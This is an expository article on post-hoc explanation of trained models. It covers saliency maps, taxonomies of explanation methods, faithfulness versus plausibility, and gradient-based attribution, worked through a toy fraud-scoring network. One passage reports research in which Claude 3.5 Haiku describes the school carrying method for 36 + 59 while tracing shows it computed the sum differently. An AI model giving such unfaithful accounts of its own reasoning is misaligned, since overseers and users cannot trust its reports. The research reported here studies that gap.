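# Explaining trained models after the fact: families of post-hoc methods, saliency maps, and the alternative of interpretable design

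## Training a model first and explaining it afterwards

Post-hoc explanation means training a machine-learning model first and then using a separate procedure to explain its predictions. It is the usual way to explain models that screen loan applications, read medical scans or write text, since most of them are trained to predict accurately. For an image classifier, the explanation is often a saliency map, a heat map over the picture that is supposed to mark the regions that mattered most to the classification. For a credit model, it may be a list of the applicant's details with a score beside each one. The main alternative is to restrict the model from the start to a form that people can read, so that its own workings serve as the explanation.

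### What training optimises

A model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, add that past data determine the function's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. They accept that Newton's law of gravitation is then also a model, with one constant to measure, and that a neural network differs from such a law only in size. That difference makes a network harder to understand, because nobody can hold billions of parameters in mind the way a physicist can hold Newton's formula.

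Training is the search for parameters that make the predictions good, and the search needs a number that defines "good". That number is the objective, or the loss when lower is better. For a language model that produces text one word or word fragment at a time, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the standard objective in a form equivalent to

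L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(word i | all the words before it)

where N is the length of the text and p is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A word that received probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a word that received 0.01 adds about 4.6. An algorithm adjusts the parameters over and over in whatever direction lowers L.

L depends only on the model's probabilities and the actual words, not on how the model arrives at those probabilities. If two models agree on the probability of every word, they get the same L, even if one is a page of rules and the other is several billion multiplications.

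Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes an image classifier trained on photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may label everything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on new photographs of the same kind. The usual tests cannot catch this because they only compare predictions with correct answers. Lipton infers from this that people who ask for an interpretation in addition to a good test score must want something the score doesn't measure. In this example, they might want some assurance about how the classifier would label a traffic cone.

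Developers do not choose the computation that training produces, and they often cannot follow it. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its Claude models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". But training can still produce readable structure even when the objective does not require it. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that much of the apparent opacity comes from bad tools. The Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that in 2023 Cammarata could make sense of only 1.7% of the neurons in an early language model, GPT-2 XL. With the help of current AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings can guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may do something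 different in combination.

People call a model a black box when they cannot follow its computation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for this opacity. Some functions are too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks usually are, and others are proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, takes more than 130 factors as input, and its owner keeps the formula secret. The two problems need different remedies, because publishing a secret formula would let people inspect it, whereas anyone can already download the parameters of many large neural networks and still learn little about how they work.

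### Two ways to get an explanation

One formula from Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, is enough to show where the approaches part. It describes training as the search for the model f that minimises

(1/n) · Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

The zᵢ are the n training examples. The penalty grows as the model gets harder to read, and the constraint is a rule that f must satisfy, such as being a decision tree. The constant C sets the weight of readability relative to accuracy.

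Suppose the penalty simply counts the input variables that a model uses, and C is 0.01. A model with 20 variables and an average loss of 0.30 then costs 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. A model with 3 variables and a loss of 0.33 costs 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, so training prefers it. Set C to zero and the preference flips to the 20-variable model. (The gap in loss is invented for the arithmetic. Rudin and colleagues deny that readable models are less accurate as a general matter.)

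Ordinary training sets C to zero and imposes no constraint. Anyone who wants an explanation then applies a separate tool to the finished model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), which is critical of this approach, calls it the dominant paradigm and describes the tool as a secondary procedure that approximates or summarises the model's behaviour in terms people understand. The tool may be a short calculation on the network itself or a second model trained to imitate the first. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also critical, describes the workflow as training the most capable model possible and then trying to reverse-engineer it.

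The other approach keeps the penalty or the constraint. Rudin describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form". The model may use only a handful of variables, or its risk score may be allowed only to rise with the number of past offences. Which constraints help depends on the domain. Rudin and colleagues point out that a short list of variables makes a model of patient records easier to read, but using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier clearer. Lipton prefers the word "transparency" and distinguishes three levels of it, according to whether a person can understand the whole model, its separate parts or the training algorithm. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that in neural networks the constraint often covers a single component and leaves the rest a black box.

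That 2024 paper also describes what each camp believes. People who design readable models hold that only a model designed to be explained can be explained. People who work on post-hoc tools hold that black boxes can be explained too, even if doing so is hard, and that unrestricted models will serve more purposes. Much of the choice is practical. Companies like to take a general-purpose model off the shelf and think about explanations later, and many lack the expertise to build a readable one. A bank that buys a finished model cannot change its training objective, but it can still run a post-hoc tool on it. Lipton counts it as an advantage of post-hoc methods that they do not reduce the model's predictive performance. People have long disputed whether these reasons justify using post-hoc methods in courts and hospitals.

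### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" in conflicting ways. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can read and "explainable" for black boxes explained by a second model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, state that they use the words interchangeably. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure, while explainability concerns its scientific content, meaning how well one can map the model onto what physicists already know. Either can come from the design or from analysis after training. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) describes interpretability as giving insight into the data and explainability as giving insight into the model.

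The disagreement affects how people classify methods. For example, a picture of what one layer of a neural network responds to belongs to explainable machine learning in Rudin's vocabulary, because it is made to account for a black box. Gambhir and colleagues give that kind of inspection as an example of a model being interpretable but not explainable.

Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in the appendix to *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, collect definitions from thirteen publications and find no common view among them. One definition makes interpretability depend on the reader, so a model may be interpretable to one person and not to another. Another equates the two terms. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports the same confusion and offers working definitions without expecting to settle it.

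From here on, *post-hoc explanation* means only an explanation that a separate procedure computes from a model after training. *Inherently interpretable model* means only a model designed so that specified parts of its computation serve as the explanation. "Explanation" alone covers both kinds of explanation.

### Convincing explanations and correct ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model behaves or computes, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many authors conflate the two. A simple calculation shows why this matters.

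In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the sum 36 + 59 to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it gave an explanation that few readers would think to question. It described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

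The researchers then traced the computation and found two parallel paths. One produces a rough total, near 92. The other handles only the last digits, like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. Neither path includes carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide.

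The traced account may be wrong, because the tracing is done on a more legible replacement that imitates the original model imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The tracing is itself a post-hoc explanation, used here as evidence against another one.

The deciding evidence for the last-digit account comes from an intervention. The researchers found the same table entry for 6 and 9 active in a different task, where the model has to complete the publication year in a journal citation. When they replaced it inside the original model with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the last-digit account implies. This is good evidence that the model uses the table, though it comes from the citation task and not from the bare sum. No comparable evidence supports the explanation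 of carrying.

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure by showing people explanations and asking what they think. Faithfulness is much harder to measure, and asking people does not help. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model's computation would already understand that computation and would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to the next. This is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

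A misleading explanation is most dangerous when somebody acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and a persuasive explanation, which the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, worse than one that looks like nonsense, because the judge will rely on it. Lipton adds that developers who tune explanations until users like them may unintentionally be tuning for misleading ones.

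Jacovi and Goldberg treat the label "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a component of many language models that assigns weights to parts of the text. Some researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the output.

### A model small enough to check by hand

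With a real network nobody has the correct explanation to compare against. A toy model gets round this, because anyone can see everything it does. Let a payment company score transactions for fraud with

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

where x1 and x2 are two warning signs: say, a device the customer has never used before and a delivery address in the wrong country. Each is 0 when the sign is absent and 1 when it is fully present, with values in between for weaker signs. The function adds the signs and cuts the total off at 1, so either sign on its own is enough for the maximum score.

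| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | f(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The function comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents it as a tiny neural network. The network has one hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), and outputs the score 1 − h. When both signs are absent, h is 1 and the score is 0. Once the signs add up to 1 or more, h is 0 and the score stays at 1, a condition known as saturation. Large networks contain many units that saturate, so the example is less artificial than it looks.

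It also shows why "how the model behaves or computes" covers two different things, since an explanation can match the model's output for every input and still misdescribe the steps. Someone who had seen only the four rows of the table might explain the score as the larger of the two signs. That fits every row but fails at (0.5, 0.5), where the larger sign is 0.5 and the model's score is 1. "Add the signs and cap the total at 1" gives the right output for every input, but the network uses different steps. It starts from 1, subtracts the signs, replaces any negative result with zero, and subtracts what is left from 1.

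The transaction to explain is in the last row, x = (1, 1). Both warning signs are present and the score is 1. The company wants to know how much of that score to attribute to each sign.

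## How explanation methods are sorted into families

The payment company's question about the transaction (1, 1) has more than one kind of answer. A tool might return a number for each warning sign, a rule such as "either sign alone is enough", or a similar transaction from the past. Researchers have built so many of these tools that there is now a small literature on how to sort them. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) mentions six papers from 2021 alone that offered a taxonomy.

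There are two basic ways to build a taxonomy of explanation methods. One is to group methods that share a strategy or theme. The other is to ask several separate questions about every method and classify it by the combination of answers.

### Grouping by theme

Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, do both, for methods that explain models of tissue slides. Their thematic grouping has five families:

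- Backpropagation-based methods compute gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
- Perturbation-based methods alter the input and record what happens to the output.
- Feature-based methods credit meaningful units such as cells or glands instead of pixels.
- Concept-based methods use properties that a pathologist can name, such as dead tissue.
- Example-based methods point to other cases.

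These families are defined by different criteria. "Backpropagation" and "perturbation" name a procedure, while "feature", "concept" and "example" name what the explanation consists of, so a method can belong to two families at once. SHAP, for example, credits each feature by measuring what it adds to different subsets of the others. That is a kind of perturbation, yet Innani and colleagues put SHAP in the feature family. They also place attention weights in the backpropagation family "for organisational convenience", although a model computes those weights while making its prediction and needs no gradient for them.

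A grouping by theme can also include methods that don't belong. Mitros and Mac Namee (2018), in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, divide post-hoc methods into those that explain what the model has learned and those that explain why it behaved as it did in a particular case. The first group includes an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with stored examples. They describe that classifier as interpretable by design, so it isn't a post-hoc method.

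Speith finds taxonomies that mix themes with dimensions the most problematic. Several popular ones list four classes at their lowest level: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complex model's behaviour near one input, plausibly belongs to all four, although the layout suggests that each method belongs to only one.

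### The common dimensions

The alternative is to consider each question separately. Most authors ask versions of the same few questions, and the fraud model is small enough that we can apply each one to it.

**Post-hoc or inherent.** An explanation is post-hoc if the company gets it by running a tool on its finished network. If the company used a short scorecard instead of the network, the points on the card would be an inherent explanation. The distinction does not depend on the model's size. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that post-hoc methods can often be used on inherently interpretable models too, so one model can have both kinds of explanation.

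Explanations can be **local**, covering a single case, or **global**, covering the model's behavior across all cases. "If the new-device sign were absent from this transaction, the score would still be 1" is a local explanation. It holds for (1, 1) but not for (1, 0), where removing that sign drops the score from 1 to 0. "The score rises with the total of the signs until the total reaches 1, and then stays there" is a global explanation. Innani and colleagues add a level in between for a region or a whole slide, and Speith mentions "cohort" explanations, which cover a group of cases.

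**Model-agnostic or model-specific.** *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two by what the explainer receives. A model-agnostic explainer receives only the model's inputs and predictions, while a model-specific one also receives the model's parameters. The company can learn that (0, 1) scores 1 by submitting that transaction, and the same test would work if a vendor swapped the network for a decision tree. To learn that the hidden unit h is 0 at (1, 1), the company has to look inside the network, and a decision tree has no h to look at.

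Explanation methods can be sorted by the form of their output, since the same finding can appear as a number, a sentence, a rule or a picture. Speith treats form as a separate dimension because it affects who can use the result. Numbers may suit an engineer better than a customer whose payment was blocked.

The three axes that Innani and colleagues use (the first three dimensions above) are not fully independent, although the paper describes them that way. An inherent explanation comes from the structure of a particular kind of model, so it cannot be model-agnostic, which leaves six of the eight possible combinations. Speith allows for this by asking about model-agnosticism only where a method is post-hoc. Methods are also spread unevenly across the six combinations. Innani and colleagues report that most methods in pathology are post-hoc, model-specific and local.

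*GFGE* (2026) still lists these distinctions as the usual way to organise the field, and notes that hybrid methods can have several valid labels.

### Three schemes compared

Three widely different arrangements show how much depends on which question an author asks first.

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* separates transparency, which is about how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is about what else we can learn from it. It divides post-hoc explanations into four kinds: text, visualisations, local explanations and examples. Saliency maps count as local explanations even though they are pictures, because Lipton uses "visualisation" for attempts to show what a model has learned in general. The kinds can overlap, as when a written reason for refusing one loan is both a text and a local explanation.

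Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter in the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, arranges methods in a tree that first separates models interpretable by design from post-hoc methods. Post-hoc methods are then divided into model-specific and model-agnostic, and only the model-agnostic ones are divided further into local and global. The tree places saliency maps with the model-specific methods for neural networks and LIME with the local model-agnostic methods, although both do much the same job for the user, scoring the inputs behind one prediction. Molnar does not insist on these boundaries and advises readers to mix approaches freely.

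In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) at IBM present a taxonomy for people who have to choose an explanation tool. It accompanies AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit that launched with eight explanation methods. The taxonomy is a decision tree with a question at each fork. Suppose a bank has refused Bob a loan and Bob wants to know what to change. A fixed explanation is enough, so Bob chooses "static" rather than "interactive". The explanation should be about the model rather than the data set, about one decision ("local"), and about a model the bank has already built ("post-hoc"). Bob wants the explanation to refer to details in the application, so the last choice is "features".

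A loan officer who wants to check an approval makes the same choices until the last one, then picks "samples" to see similar applicants whom the bank also approved. An executive who wants to understand the model as a whole chooses "global" at an earlier step and ends at a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original.

Saliency methods follow the same path through the tree as Bob: static, model, local, post-hoc, features. Arya and colleagues also put LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations there. (A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision.) The tree has a "visualize" leaf only under global methods, so drawing a method's scores as a heat map doesn't change where it belongs.

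The toolkit's taxonomy tree leaves out whether a method needs access to the model's internals. Bob has no reason to care about this, but whoever installs the tool does, so the software makes the distinction. It has one class for black-box local explainers, which generally need only the prediction function, and another for white-box local explainers, which generally need internals such as the loss.

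### What gets the credit, and by which technique

All three schemes focus on explaining predictions in terms of the input. A prediction also depends on the model's training examples and internal parts, and separate research communities have developed methods for attributing predictions to each. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution to inputs, training examples and internal parts. These methods could attribute the fraud score to the new-device sign, an old fraud case in the training data, or the hidden unit h.

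Their grid crosses these three targets with three techniques. The table gives one representative method for each cell.

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Causal tracing |
| Gradient | Vanilla gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

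Methods in different families can share the same basic idea, which is to change something and measure the effect. Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square and records the change in the prediction. Leave-one-out removes one training example, retrains the model and records the change. Causal tracing interferes with components inside the network. Leaving out an example takes much more computation than covering a patch, because it requires a whole new training run rather than one more run of the model. Influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating its effect from gradients and the curvature of the loss.

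In the bottom row, LIME fits a linear model whose inputs are 1 for each feature that is present and 0 for each that is absent. Datamodels use training examples in place of features. Researchers train the model on many subsets of the data, then fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output based on which examples were in the subset.

The grid is useful because it shows where one community could borrow from another. The Shapley value, the idea from game theory behind SHAP, already has versions for all three targets. But Zhang and colleagues list second-order gradient methods only for inputs and training data, not for components. Such a gap may mean that nobody has tried the method, or that it would not work.

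The rows overlap more than the columns do. Zhang and colleagues say that LIME also counts as a perturbation method, since it alters inputs to fit its line, and the same goes for Datamodels. They also draw on earlier work by Han and others that describes eight feature methods, including occlusion, vanilla gradients and LIME, as one procedure. Each approximates f with a simpler function g in some neighbourhood of the input, and the eight differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the error of the approximation. The columns differ in what is being scored, so a score for a warning sign cannot replace one for an old fraud case. The grid covers only methods that assign scores, which leaves out rules, counterfactuals and written explanations.

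### Søgaard's case against the taxonomies

In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2022) reviewed ten taxonomies and found that each was redundant, incomplete or inconsistent.

Some taxonomies include distinctions that partly or wholly repeat others. Carvalho and colleagues (2019) separate intrinsic from post-hoc methods and then "in-model" from "post-model" methods, which is the same distinction. Molnar's 2019 scheme treated model-agnosticism as a separate dimension, although every model-agnostic method is also post-hoc. The current version avoids this by applying that distinction only to post-hoc methods. In the scheme of Das and colleagues (2020), all the gradient-based methods are post-hoc and all the intrinsic methods are global.

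Other taxonomies leave some methods without a class. Atanasova and colleagues (2020) have classes for gradients, perturbation and simplification, and Søgaard asks which would include a method that tracks attention through a network's layers. Kotonya and Toni (2020) have a class for attention, but none for the gates that control the flow of information in some older language models. Danilevsky and colleagues (2020) admit that their survey leans towards local methods. Chen and colleagues (2021) have no class for concepts or rules.

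Inconsistency is the most serious fault because it means the classes are based on different criteria. Guidotti and colleagues (2018) treat "explains an outcome" and "inspects a black box" as separate classes, but a gradient computed for one prediction does both. A group led by a different Zhang (2020) lists hidden semantics, which are part of a model, alongside examples and rules, which are forms of explanation. Adadi and Berrada (2019) rely on the label "model-specific", whose meaning shifts as new architectures appear. Søgaard asks how they would classify a method that works on every known model but not on every possible one.

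Because of these faults, the taxonomies disagree about four of the six methods that appear in more than one of them. For example, most call LIME local, while Das and colleagues call it both local and global. Speith found a clearer contradiction in a partly different set of papers. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both measure an input's contribution against a neutral baseline. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based, while Samek and Müller say that DeepLIFT exploits the network's structure and that integrated gradients works by perturbation.

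Søgaard's broadest objection is to the term "post-hoc", which changes meaning between local and global methods. For a local method such as a gradient, it means after inference, when a tool explains a prediction the model has already made. For a global method, it means after training. One such method is the probing classifier, a small model that researchers train to detect some property in a network's internal activity. Søgaard therefore concludes that any taxonomy that crosses post-hoc and intrinsic with local and global is inconsistent.

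Authors still use "post-hoc" in different ways. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for methods applied after training, *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025) for methods applied after the model has made a prediction, and *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) for methods applied after both.

Still, the two meanings are closer than Søgaard suggests. A tool that runs after a trained model's prediction also runs after its training, so "after training" covers both groups. It also covers attention weights, which a trained model produces while predicting, but requiring that a *separate* procedure compute the explanation excludes them. A few cases are hard to classify under any wording, such as a probing classifier that learns alongside the model during the last round of training.

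### Søgaard's replacement, and whether LIME fits it

Søgaard discards the post-hoc distinction and keeps two others. A method is global if it has at least one inductive function, a step that fits new parameters by minimising an objective over the model and a sample of inputs, and local otherwise. A method is backward if it passes quantities such as gradients or relevance scores through the network from output to input, and forward otherwise.

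Methods can be local or global and forward or backward, which gives four classes. Gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are local and backward. Reading attention weights is local and forward. Probing classifiers and simple models trained to imitate the original are global and forward. The global and backward class contains methods that many surveys omit, such as pruning a network until it is simple enough to study.

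Søgaard's scheme does not consider the form of the explanation. *Explainable Natural Language Processing, by Anders Søgaard* (Zhang, 2023), a review of the book that introduced the scheme, reports that Søgaard calls classifying methods by what their explanations look like the "method-form fallacy." The scheme's strictness lets Søgaard draw conclusions about whole classes of methods. For example, he concludes that only global methods can be unfaithful, because a global method fits something and the fit may be poor, whereas a local method only reads off a quantity, which people may misinterpret but which cannot itself be wrong.

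LIME makes altered copies of one input, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the results by minimising an error. This fitting step is an inductive function, and Søgaard gives linear approximation as an example of one. LIME is therefore global by the definition, but Søgaard lists it among the local methods as "local uptraining".

The definition in the earlier book gives a different result. It calls a method global if it needs a representative sample of data. LIME generates its own sample from a single input, so it counts as local. But Søgaard's conclusion about faithfulness then fails, because LIME still fits a formula to that sample. Suppose the sample is the transaction (1, 1) and the three copies of it in which one or both signs are missing, which are the four rows of the fraud table. The straight-line formula that fits them best, with equal weight on each, is 0.25 + 0.5·x1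 + 0.5·x2. It gives (1, 1) a score of 1.25, while the model gives 1, so a method that is local in the book's sense can still describe the model wrongly.

One could repair the scheme by separating whether a method fits something from whether it needs representative data. LIME does the first but not the second. This change would give Søgaard's scheme three dimensions instead of two, and the taxonomies that Søgaard criticises grew by adding dimensions in the same way.

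### Where saliency maps belong

A gradient saliency map and LIME both score the inputs behind a single prediction. The schemes disagree about whether that makes them relatives.

| Scheme | Gradient saliency map | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Post-hoc, local explanation | Post-hoc, local explanation |
| Arya and colleagues | Local, post-hoc, features | Local, post-hoc, features |
| Molnar | Post-hoc, model-specific | Post-hoc, model-agnostic, local |
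| Innani and colleagues | Backpropagation-based | Perturbation-based |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input features, gradient | Input features, linear approximation |
| Søgaard | Local, backward | Local, forward |

Lipton and the IBM group sort methods by what the user receives, so they keep the two together. The other four separate them because they sort at least partly by how the tool works or what access it needs.

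The phrase "saliency map" is ambiguous in the same way. Lipton uses it for a technique, describing the typical saliency map as a gradient of the output with respect to the input. Zhang and colleagues use it for a form of output, since they also apply it to the picture that occlusion produces without a gradient. Chrysostomou (2022), in *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, another review of Søgaard's book, reports that the book discusses heat maps separately from the methods, as one of several forms an explanation can take.

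Barbiero and colleagues argue that the visual format of an explanation hardly matters, because anyone can turn a saliency map into a bar chart of feature importance, or the reverse, as long as both cover the same features. They are right about the format, so a study comparing heat maps with bar charts only compares ways of displaying scores. But the scores behind two similar displays may still disagree.

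From here on, *saliency map* means any heat map of scores drawn over an input, and *gradient saliency map* means one computed from gradients. Gradient saliency maps are post-hoc, local and model-specific, and belong to a family of methods that work backwards through the network. A second family removes or alters parts of the input. It includes LIME, which fits its linear model to the outputs for altered inputs. Other post-hoc methods use a stand-in model, examples, concepts or the network's internal parts instead of input scores. These groups are based on technique where possible, and they overlap.

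The fraud transaction can be treated as a two-pixel image, with one pixel for each warning sign. Its gradient saliency map is blank because a slight change to either sign leaves the score at 1. A map based on the straight-line fit gives each pixel a value of 0.5.

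## Saliency maps made from gradients and backward passes

The gradient saliency map of the fraud transaction is blank, even though the model gives that transaction the maximum score. Researchers have built a family of methods to fix this and other problems with plain gradients.

### From slopes to a heat map

The gradient of a model at an input is a list of slopes, one for each feature. The slope ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the prediction changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. A weaker transaction, (0.3, 0.2), scores 0.5. Raising its new-device sign by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01, so the slope for that sign is 1. The slope for the address sign is also 1, so the gradient is (1, 1). For the transaction (1, 1), where the score has saturated, the gradient is (0, 0).

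A gradient-based saliency map uses the slopes of the model's output with respect to its input, with the parameters held fixed. Training uses gradients with respect to the parameters instead. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing both, starts at the output and multiplies the slopes of successive steps until it reaches the input. One backward pass gives the slopes for every input feature. Perturbation methods need at least one run of the model per feature, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so treating each number as a feature would require at least that many runs.

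Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify the method by starting from a linear model. If the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear formula approximates it close to any one image, and the weights in that formula are the gradient of the score. To draw the map, they compute this gradient for one class, such as "dog". Each colour pixel has three gradient values, for red, green and blue, and the largest in absolute value sets the pixel's brightness.

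They also used the maps to locate objects. A segmentation algorithm took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, then assigned the rest by colour. In a 2013 localisation contest, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The network had been trained only on image labels, without marked locations, so its gradients must carry some information about where objects are, but this doesn't show that the bright pixels are the ones the network relies on.

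A map's appearance also depends on how people draw it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that a few pixels often have far larger slopes than the rest, and the map may come out almost entirely black unless one caps them, for example at the 99th percentile. People also choose whether to keep the sign of each slope or take its absolute value. Brightening a dark ball on a light background may lower the score for "ball", while brightening a white ball on a dark background may raise it, so absolute values gave clearer maps of ordinary photographs. But handwritten digits are always white on black in the usual data set, so a positive slope is informative for them.

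### Multiplying by the input

A slope measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. In a linear model, a feature with a weight of 2 and a value of 0 has a slope of 2 but adds nothing to the score. *Gradient times input* corrects for this by multiplying the two:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the transaction (0.3, 0.2), the scores are 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to the model's output of 0.5. For (1, 1), the scores are still zero because the slopes are zero.

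The scores can also jump when the input changes slightly. The two signals in the transaction (0.5, 0.49) get scores of 0.5 and 0.49, but both signals in (0.5, 0.51) get zero, although the model's output only rises from 0.99 to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same kind of jump in a single network unit and consider it an artefact of the gradient.

Multiplying the gradient by the input image usually makes the saliency map sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. Black pixels usually have the value 0, so the map can't highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on the ball.

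### Averaging away the noise

Plain gradient maps of photographs are speckled, with bright pixels scattered where people see nothing of interest. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this happens because gradients can fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. When they gradually changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, the gradient values for one pixel varied widely, although the network kept giving the correct label.

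Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map, repeats this n times and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + noise)

Here ∇f is the gradient. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Any other gradient method can use the same averaging.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that averaging the signed gradients over noisy copies of x gives exactly the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at x is the average of f over those copies. A common variant averages absolute values instead, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Even the signed average can misdescribe the original model where that model's behaviour changes within the range of the noise.

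SmoothGrad hardly helps with saturation. At (1, 1) with 20% noise, only about one copy in 5,000 has signs that add up to less than 1, so a map made from 50 copies will almost certainly be blank. About three quarters of the copies also contain a sign greater than 1, which no real transaction has. *AdaptGrad* (2024) makes this criticism for images, where copies outside the valid range of pixel values add noise that the paper puts at up to 12.6%.

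The evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Its inventors inspected 200 images and judged the maps more coherent than plain gradients, but nobody knew which pixels the network used. They concede that the speckle in plain gradient maps might accurately reflect the network's behavior, in which case averaging would remove real information.

### Guided backpropagation

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) instead sharpened the pictures by changing the backward pass. Most image networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The fraud network's hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), is a ReLU. Three methods differ in which signals they pass back through a ReLU.

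| Method | The backward signal passes through a unit if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the unit's input was positive when the model made its prediction |
| Deconvolutional network | the signal itself is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | both conditions hold |

Guided backpropagation follows only chains of active units along which the signal stays positive. Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but tended to fail, especially on images with a uniform background.

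Shrikumar and colleagues point out that discarding negative signals can hide real influences, and the fraud network is an extreme case. Its output is 1 − h, so the signal reaching h is always −1, and guided backpropagation always discards it. Both signs get zero even at (0.3, 0.2), where the score rises with each of them. Two hidden units could compute the same function, as max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). Guided backpropagation would then give each sign a value of 1, including at (1, 1). The two networks give every transaction the same score, so the maps differ only because the networks are built differently.

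### Integrated Gradients

A slope at (1, 1) cannot show how the score got to 1, because the rise happened earlier, while the signs were still weak. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, adds up the slopes along the way. It needs a *baseline* x′, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages each feature's slope over the journey. It then multiplies that average by the feature's total change:

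IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

For the fraud transaction with baseline (0, 0), the path consists of the points (α, α), where the signs add up to 2α. The slope for each sign is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Each sign changes by 1 along the path, so its attribution is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

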